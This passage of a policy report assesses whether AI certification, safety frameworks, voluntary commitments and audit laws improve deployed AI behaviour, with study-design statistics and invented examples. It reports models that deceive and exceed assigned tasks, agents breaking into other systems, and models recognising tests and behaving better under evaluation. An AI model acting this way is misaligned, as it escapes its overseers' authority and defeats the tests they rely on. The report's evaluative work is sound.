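Nobody knows how many such incidents Anthropic would have had without a certificate, or how quickly it would have found them. Public pressure, legal risk and its own research might have led to the same searches and corrections. The certificate could also have helped without leaving evidence that it did, for example if an audit prompted the company to keep the transcripts that made the later searches possible.

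Comparing the number of incidents that companies disclose would not help either, because that number also depends on how many incidents each company detects and publishes. If a careful company has 100 incidents and detects and publishes 40% of them, it reports 40. A careless company that has 200 but detects and publishes only 5% reports 10. OpenAI, which also advertises certification, disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior in September 2026, according to Fortune. The largest developers run the most tests and also have strong commercial reasons to get certified, so these disclosures do not show that certified companies have more incidents.

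### A study that could measure it

To measure the effect of certification, researchers would need to run the same behavior tests on certified and comparable uncertified products, before and after the first group was certified. They could find companies that had applied for certification and pair each one's product with a similar product from a company that had not applied.

Both products in each pair should use the same underlying model where possible. Many AI products run on models from a few suppliers, and one supplier's update can change hundreds of products overnight. That update is less likely to distort the comparison if both products use the updated model.

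The researchers should test each product as customers use it, with its filters, instructions and tools. For a chatbot, they might count wrong answers, harmful answers and mistaken refusals. For an agent that can act in other software, they might count unauthorized actions on copies of real websites. The test questions would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train on them, and graders should not know which products are certified. Products might also detect the tests and behave unusually well, which would bias the comparison if certification changed how well products detect them.

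Testing should start perhaps 18 months before certification and continue every few months. If companies improve mainly by learning from the management system, their products should get better while they prepare for the audit, so a first test just before it would miss most of the gain. Several early rounds would also show whether the two groups had been improving at the same rate.

The comparison group is especially important here because AI models are improving quickly, so even uncertified products would probably get better during the study.

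Another comparison is between certified and uncertified products at the same company. If the uncertified products improve just as much, the cause may be something that affects the whole company, such as a new head of safety. But staff may also apply what they learned from the certified products to the rest, so equal improvement would not prove that certification had no effect. The waiting-list lottery suggested by the South African hospital trial would avoid some of these problems if enough companies applied at once.

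The researchers could also measure how quickly a company notices faults. With the company's permission, they might plant a harmless error, such as a wrong opening time in a chatbot's reference documents, without telling the staff who monitor the chatbot. They would count the days until someone corrected it. Given how long the incidents at Anthropic took to be noticed, certification might affect this delay as much as it affects the number of faults.

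### How large the study would have to be

Researchers commonly plan for 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that if certification has no effect, the study has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. The second means that if there is a real effect of the expected size, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. For a single product whose violation rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of prompts needed in each period is approximately

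n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting a fall from 4% to 3% therefore takes 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 5,300 prompts before and 5,300 after. Smaller differences and rarer failures require many more prompts.

| Fall in violation rate | Prompts needed per period |
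|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% to 3% | 5,300 |
| 4% to 3.5% | 22,700 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 471,000 |

The formula assumes the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten different questions, because a product that fails one rewording will often fail the others. If the results within each set of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the researchers need 5.5 times as many prompts (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 29,000 per period to detect a fall from 4% to 3%.

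A comparison product adds its own uncertainty. If its rate stays at 4% while the certified product's rate falls from 4% to 3%, researchers need about 11,300 independent prompts per product in each period to detect the difference between the two changes.

Even then, the result would apply only to that pair of products. One might have improved because its company hired a good engineer. To estimate the effect of certification in general, the researchers need many companies, and the number depends on how much the changes vary from one company to another. If the changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, detecting an average difference of 1 point takes

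2 × 7.85 × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 63 companies in each group

This assumes that the tests measure each company's change exactly. If each company is tested with 5,300 prompts per period, random error raises the requirement only slightly, to 65 companies per group. With 1,000 prompts, it rises to 74. The first design needs almost 1.4 million prompts in all and the second about 300,000, so if prompts are expensive to write and grade, recruiting nine more companies per group is better than testing each one so thoroughly.

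If a study of this size found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to +0.7 points, which would rule out an average benefit of a full point.

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so researchers could not find 63 certified and 63 uncertified developers to compare. They would have to study mostly companies that build products on other companies' models, like the bank with its chatbot. These companies often can't retrain the model, so the result might not apply to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

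## Whether published safety frameworks and required audits are carried out

AI companies also make safety promises that no certification body checks, including pledges to governments and published safety frameworks, which set out the companies' own rules for testing models and deciding when to release them. Researchers have graded these promises several times, but mostly by reading what the companies publish. Better evidence comes from cases where a company held back a model, and from New York City, where the law requires employers to have hiring software audited.

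### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers try to provoke dangerous behavior from new models (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report their models' limitations. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

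In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

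The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images so that people can recognize them, but half of the companies made no models that produce either and could earn these points without doing anything. The average for red-teaming was only 35%. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another. Palantir's score would account for the difference, since it is zero in the text and 100% in a table.

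These scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so publicly scores zero on that commitment. A company can also score a point even if some of its conduct conflicts with the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, but Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

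Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed what companies do. For example, every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

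At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that resulted. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

The study scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

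The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues describe it as aspirational. But a framework that matched the best existing score on each criterion would score 54% overall, so the companies could score much higher by copying one another.

The frameworks were especially vague about how much risk a company would accept. All 12 scored below 25% on this, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure severity. Seven scored zero on whether they involve internal auditors.

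Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the companies' frameworks, not whether the companies followed them or whether the processes in them were any good. A company with careful staff but a short document would score badly. A company could also score well for defining a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, just as the bank in the earlier example could satisfy its auditor with a tolerance of 5% wrong answers.

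### Grades that mix documents and behavior

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, collected company documents, benchmark results and questionnaire answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

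Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Every company did worse on its plans for keeping control of far more powerful AI (existential safety) than on its safety framework, except those that failed both. Anthropic, for example, received a D+ for existential safety and a B− for its safety framework.

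Some of this evidence concerns what models do, but the overall grade combines it with evidence on governance and openness. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use. A company's documents can also differ from its models' behavior. Alibaba Cloud had no published safety framework and received a D−, yet its models did better on benchmarks than the reviewers had expected.

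| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Disclosure of actions | Written commitments | A mix of disclosure, policy and behavior |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns. The agreement among the assessments is weaker evidence than it looks because all three rely heavily on what companies publish, which favors companies that publish a lot.

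### Models that OpenAI held back

A framework can affect deployed behavior if it leads a company to change or withhold a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

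OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this threshold, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it added protections, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced security abilities at first.

OpenAI also reported, from its own tests, that Astra behaved differently from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When prompts were designed to get around the models' safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard security tasks and left other systems within reach as bait. Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

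The threshold was not the only cause of this improvement. OpenAI's agents had earlier compromised another organization's systems during a security test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of that incident and designed the bait test with it in mind. It would probably have strengthened its safeguards even if no model had reached the threshold. *Path to Astra* cites the Preparedness Framework as the reason for the extra safeguards and does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, although OpenAI advertises its certification to that standard.

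The next model gives clearer evidence of an effect on what customers use. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done during a task.

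The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI withheld it. If OpenAI had released it and it had behaved as it did in the tests, customers would have had a product that exceeded its instructions more often and was less open about doing so. The studies that grade documents cannot show such a direct effect.

It is less clear that a rule produced the decision. "Didn't quite meet the bar" could refer to a passing score that OpenAI had fixed beforehand or to a judgment that managers made after seeing the results. If it was a judgment, the next model might face a lower bar without anyone outside noticing. There was also outside pressure. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes the decision as a delay, presents it as part of the company's wider effort to slow the pace of AI, and refers to new safety pressures on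 the industry.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The case partly supports this objection, because OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted them and chose what to disclose. The public therefore learned of the failed model only because the company, or someone who spoke to the press, revealed it.

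### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, though the month before, Anthropic had reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

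This is weaker evidence about deployed behavior than the GPT-6.1 case. The model does not exist yet, so nobody has tested it and found problems with it, and nobody can compare it with the model Anthropic would have trained six weeks earlier. The models customers already use did not change. The next model may behave better if Anthropic spends the six weeks on better training methods, but Anthropic could instead spend them on security and train the model as planned. Later tests might show an improvement over earlier Claude models without showing how much of it came from the delay.

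In the same announcement, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This affects deployment more directly, because it makes release depend on a safeguard. The pause's effect will depend on how much improvement Anthropic requires before lifting it.

### Loosened frameworks and missed promises

The Future of Life Institute found that earlier in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

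The companies' explanations mostly concern their competitors. Anthropic, which rewrote its framework in February 2026, argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed.

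This argument has some merit, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and influence to less careful rivals. But if each company's standards depend on what the others do, one careless release can give all of them a reason to lower their standards. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four companies that had softened their pledges by June, yet OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September and Anthropic delayed its training run in November. The text of their frameworks would have been a poor basis for predicting either decision. By the same reasoning, a strict framework does not guarantee that a company will stop when it reaches its own limit.

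Some companies have also missed steps they had promised to take. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document where developers normally report test results, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyberattack skills. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a working threshold would have held up the release and stayed in the framework.

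Six companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had not done so when Stelling and colleagues completed their study. The scores exclude these companies, which makes the industry's record look better than it is.

### New York City's audit law

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of how a deployed system behaves. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

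The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups. The ratio is the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the highest share for any group. For example, if a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70 (21 ÷ 30). Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met its duty to audit and may keep using the tool unless another anti-discrimination law prevents it.

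In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. If 5% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, nearly all of them had posted an audit. If half did, more than 90% of those employers had not. Outsiders can't tell which employers broke the law, because those that ignore it and those that are exempt both post nothing. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

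In 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office audited how well the city enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints from the public and had received only two. One reason may be that applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. Another is that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

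The department had also looked at 32 companies itself and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Even if some of these were lawful, the gap suggests that the small number of known violations reflects the city's methods for finding them more than employers' behavior.

### Thresholds, authority and outside access

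Local Law 144 shows that measuring behavior is not enough if no result has a consequence. GPT-6 Astra's test results mattered more because OpenAI had already written down a threshold for what it would treat as critical and tied stronger safeguards to it. The threshold describes something testers can try to observe, but it is not a single number, and deciding whether a model can exploit "many" well-protected systems takes judgment. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

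Someone must also have the power to enforce a threshold. In the GPT-6.1 case, OpenAI's leaders accepted the result of the safety tests, or at least did not override it, though they could have. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the institute urges the company to remove its leaders' ability to overrule the group. The institute found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and it found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. The hardest test of a company's rules is a dispute in which safety staff want to stop a profitable release and executives want to proceed, and none of the published cases records what happened in one.

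ISO/IEC 42001 does little to ensure that companies carry out their published safety frameworks and required audits. The manager who accepts the remaining risk may also profit from the release, and the standard does not require that anyone independent of the business be able to block it.

Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or preferred not to see, as the repeat measurements in Gujarat showed. In 2026 an outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents found gaps, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publication.

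This gives assessors access to the models as well as the procedures. But it remains voluntary, and the company being assessed set it up. A developer with more to hide could decline to do the same, leaving readers with less information about the company that most needed checking.

A law can let outsiders enforce a company's safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish their frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less, because "we will not release a model that scores above 20%" is much easier to break than "we may consider further safeguards".

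## What direct tests and legal checks add to a certificate

Safety frameworks and management-system certificates both concern what a company has committed to do. Customers can learn something from a company's procedures, but many claims about an AI product need evidence from the product itself.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The table begins with claims about procedures and ends with claims about behavior.

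| Claim by a vendor | Evidence it needs | What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Our AI risks are reviewed yearly | Dated risk assessments and minutes from several years | Good support, if the product is within the scope |
| We correct the faults we find | Several faults, followed from discovery to retest | Fair support, because auditors check a sample |
| We tested this version before release | Test results and release approval for this version | Some support, though auditors may have sampled another version |
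| Our tests resemble real use | A comparison of test questions with logs of real conversations | Little |
| Our agent can't refund more than $100 | Permission settings in the live system, and attempts to get around them | Little |
| This version rarely leaks data | Many realistic attempts to extract data from this version, and the number that succeeded | Almost none |
| The next version will rarely leak data | The same test after each update, and monitoring of real use | Evidence of a procedure for retesting, but not of the result |

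Showing that a product rarely leaks data takes a lot of testing. If testers make 3,000 varied attempts to extract data and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one such attempt in 1,000 would succeed (0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%). A product that receives a million similar requests each month could still leak data up to 1,000 times a month. The result applies only to attempts like those the testers made.

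### An invented market of 1,000 vendors

All the figures in this example are invented. A bank is choosing among 1,000 vendors of customer-service software, of which 200 sell a product with a serious defect. Certificate holders include 80% of the vendors with sound products and 60% of those with defective ones. The bank can also run a test that catches 70% of defective products and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones.

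| Vendors | Sound | Defective | Share with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Certified | 640 | 120 | 15.8% |
| Passed the test, certified or not | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Certified and passed the test | 576 | 36 | 5.9% |

A certificate lowers the bank's estimate of the chance of a defect from 20% to about 16%, and a passed test then lowers it to about 6%. The test provides more evidence than the certificate, since a pass alone would lower the estimate to about 8%. A missing certificate is also informative, because a third of the uncertified vendors (80 of 240) have a defect.

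Of the 148 certified vendors whose products fail, 64 are sound, so the bank should investigate a failure rather than automatically reject the product.

The 6% figure assumes that the test works equally well on certified and uncertified vendors' products. If certification mostly removes obvious defects, the remaining ones will be harder to find, and the true share will be higher than 6%. The 80% and 60% are also guesses. If sound and defective vendors were equally likely to be certified, the bank would learn nothing from the certificate.

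### A weakness the documents hid

A small case shows how testing can find what documents leave out. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed software that recognizes emotions in faces. An art installation used the software to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. The researchers followed a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organization, that covers the technical properties of a single AI system.

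The original documentation mainly reported how often the software chose the right emotion out of four. A reconstructed version was right about 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But tests showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would give each emotion if it had no preference. An answer given with low confidence can still be right, but an operator would have had little basis for deciding which cases were doubtful enough to send to a person.

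Autischer and colleagues then built a better version, which was right 68% of the time, above their 60% minimum. They also measured accuracy by age for the first time and found that it fell to 46% for people aged 70 and over. They accepted this because they could not find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience, but they acknowledged that other uses would require a fix. The questionnaire led to improvements, but the developers were assessing their own system, and an outside assessor might not have accepted the result for older people.

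### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test the product at least every three months. They look for harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside the product's purpose and unauthorized use of tools.

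In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. An auditor would examine the agent's permissions, transaction limits and records of past actions. A tester would try to make the agent exceed its authority. The agent could fail this test even if its permissions looked correct to the auditor.

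For AIUC-1, accredited audit firms examine the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman, which certified Anthropic to ISO/IEC 42001, was the first accredited auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. BSI also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, so the technical tests distinguish AIUC-1 more than the audit does.

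The AIUC-1 scheme also has conflicts of interest. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor chooses its auditor and which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives AIUC a reason to test strictly, but only for harms that lead to insurance claims.

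According to Schellman, AIUC's staff also help a vendor close gaps in its policies and technology before AIUC tests the product. ISO/IEC 42006 would not allow a certification body to give its ISO/IEC 42001 clients this kind of advice on managing AI.

The published AIUC-1 requirements don't set a maximum failure rate, though AIUC may apply one when it reviews the results. Announcements by certified companies give little information about failure rates. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, describes tests across more than a thousand risk scenarios, but customers can't tell from that number how often the agent failed. No published study appears to compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones.

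Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that companies can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should inform a bank's judgment but never replace it.

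### Proposed audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of outside audit for the companies that develop the most capable models. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
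| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some access to model internals, test logs and staff | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
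| 3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

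The levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so a level 3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They expected level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, to become practical by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 would need heavy investment and might be ready in 2027. The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 have some features of level 2, such as discussions with employees, but OpenAI set the terms.

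Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, because a sound finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test a well-protected public chatbot and never see an internal model with fewer safeguards. The false police tip came from an internal exercise at Anthropic, so auditors who examined only public products would probably have missed it.

Private companies and nonprofits would perform the audits. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, which would remove the conflict of interest that distorted audits in Gujarat. The rules are looser at the lower levels, where auditors would disclose their financial ties and, at level 2, avoid depending on one client for too much of their income.

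The proposal's supporters also have interests in the outcome. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits but does not intend to sell them. Fortune (2026) lists AIUC among AVERI's funders, and some of the paper's other authors work for AIUC or for groups that test models. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but nobody appears to have measured whether models behave better after such audits.

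### When a model suspects a test

A test can mislead if the model recognizes it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

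The model suspected a test in 96% of cases, but this doesn't show that the suspicion made it behave better. It might be just as suspicious during much of its ordinary work, in which case the test could still be representative. Testers could compare cases with and without the suspicion, but at this rate only about 40 in 1,000 would be without it. Those 40 might also differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

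If defective products behave well when they recognize a test, the test loses much of its value. Suppose the bank's test catches only 30% of defective products instead of 70%. Then 84 of the 120 certified vendors with a defect pass, along with 576 sound ones, and the chance of a defect after a pass is about 13%, only slightly lower than the 16% for the certificate alone.

Developers can also improve a test score without improving behavior elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes experiments on older Claude models in which training on cases similar to those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. A less direct method, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, worked better and reduced the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

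A buyer who sees only the score can't tell which kind of training produced it. Using several different tests helps. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which the company can't watch the auditors' tests, so it can't train its models to pass them.

A bank also can't rely only on its supplier's test of the model, because that test leaves out the bank's own instructions, filters and tools.

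### What a management system adds to testing

Test results go out of date, and a management system can make sure someone repeats the test. In the invented market, a certified vendor whose product passes has about a 6% chance of a serious defect. Suppose each monthly update introduces such a defect into 1% of sound products, and nobody finds or fixes it. After a year, the chance rises to about 17% (1 − 0.941 × 0.99^12), slightly higher than it was for certified vendors before the test.

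A company needs a rule for which changes require a new test. AIUC-1 gives examples of changes that should require approval, including a different model, the removal of a safeguard, and a 10% rise or fall in test performance. AIUC also recommends reassessment after changes in an agent's permissions, data or users. A change in permissions is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. For example, a chatbot that could only look up fees becomes much riskier once it can also issue refunds.

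Logs are useful partly because they record what the system did in real use, when there was no test for it to recognize. Staff can check a sample of the logs, as the bank did with fee questions, and compare the error rate with the test result. AIUC recommends recording what an agent did, which tools it used and who approved its actions. It advises against treating the model's written explanation of its reasoning as a reliable record.

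Incident handling is how staff correct a failure once it is found, as they did with the bank's outdated price list. They can also add each case to future tests. Without incident handling, a tester can report the same leak of customer data every quarter without anyone fixing it.

ISO/IEC 42001 auditors can check for retests and corrections, so the certificate is a reason to expect that a good test result will stay up to date. For a similar reason, Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management system, and AIUC-1, which covers the agent.

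### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets separate requirements for companies and their AI systems. Article 17 requires providers of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or judges creditworthiness, to have a quality management system. Articles 9 to 15 apply to each high-risk system and cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A well-managed provider still breaches the Act if its AI system fails these requirements.

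Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose, though the Act sets no general limit on errors. The provider must state that level in the instructions for use, which gives a business buying the system a figure it can check. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide such a figure. A chatbot that only answers questions about bank fees probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these rules wouldn't help its customers.

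Providers can show compliance more easily by following a harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

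ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption. European standards bodies adopted its text in March 2026, but adoption has no such legal effect without a citation under the AI Act. The standard would also be a poor substitute for the system requirements because, as Autischer and colleagues note, it is not a technical specification for individual AI systems.

The EU now has a different standard, EN 18286, for the quality-management duty. Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor that has since updated its guide, reports that the public consultation ran from October 30, 2025, to January 22, 2026, and that the standards bodies approved the standard on July 12. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the AI Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on October 19 the Commission announced the standard's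 citation in the Official Journal.

According to Lumenova AI, the presumption from EN 18286 covers only Article 17(1), on the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to prepare technical documentation before a system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It does not extend to Article 15, so a provider that follows EN 18286 would still have to prove that its hiring software is accurate and secure.

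EN 18286 belongs to a larger set of planned standards, and outsiders have had trouble following how they are made. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to address this, according to her office's November 2026 announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The tests and limits chosen for the other standards could affect deployed systems more than EN 18286 does.

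An amendment in force since July 27 also gives providers more time to comply, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements were originally due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

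Even then, for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, the provider will assess its own system and declare that it complies. No outside body has to test these systems before they go on sale. Authorities can investigate later, but how many inaccurate systems they find will depend on how often they look and whether they run their own tests.
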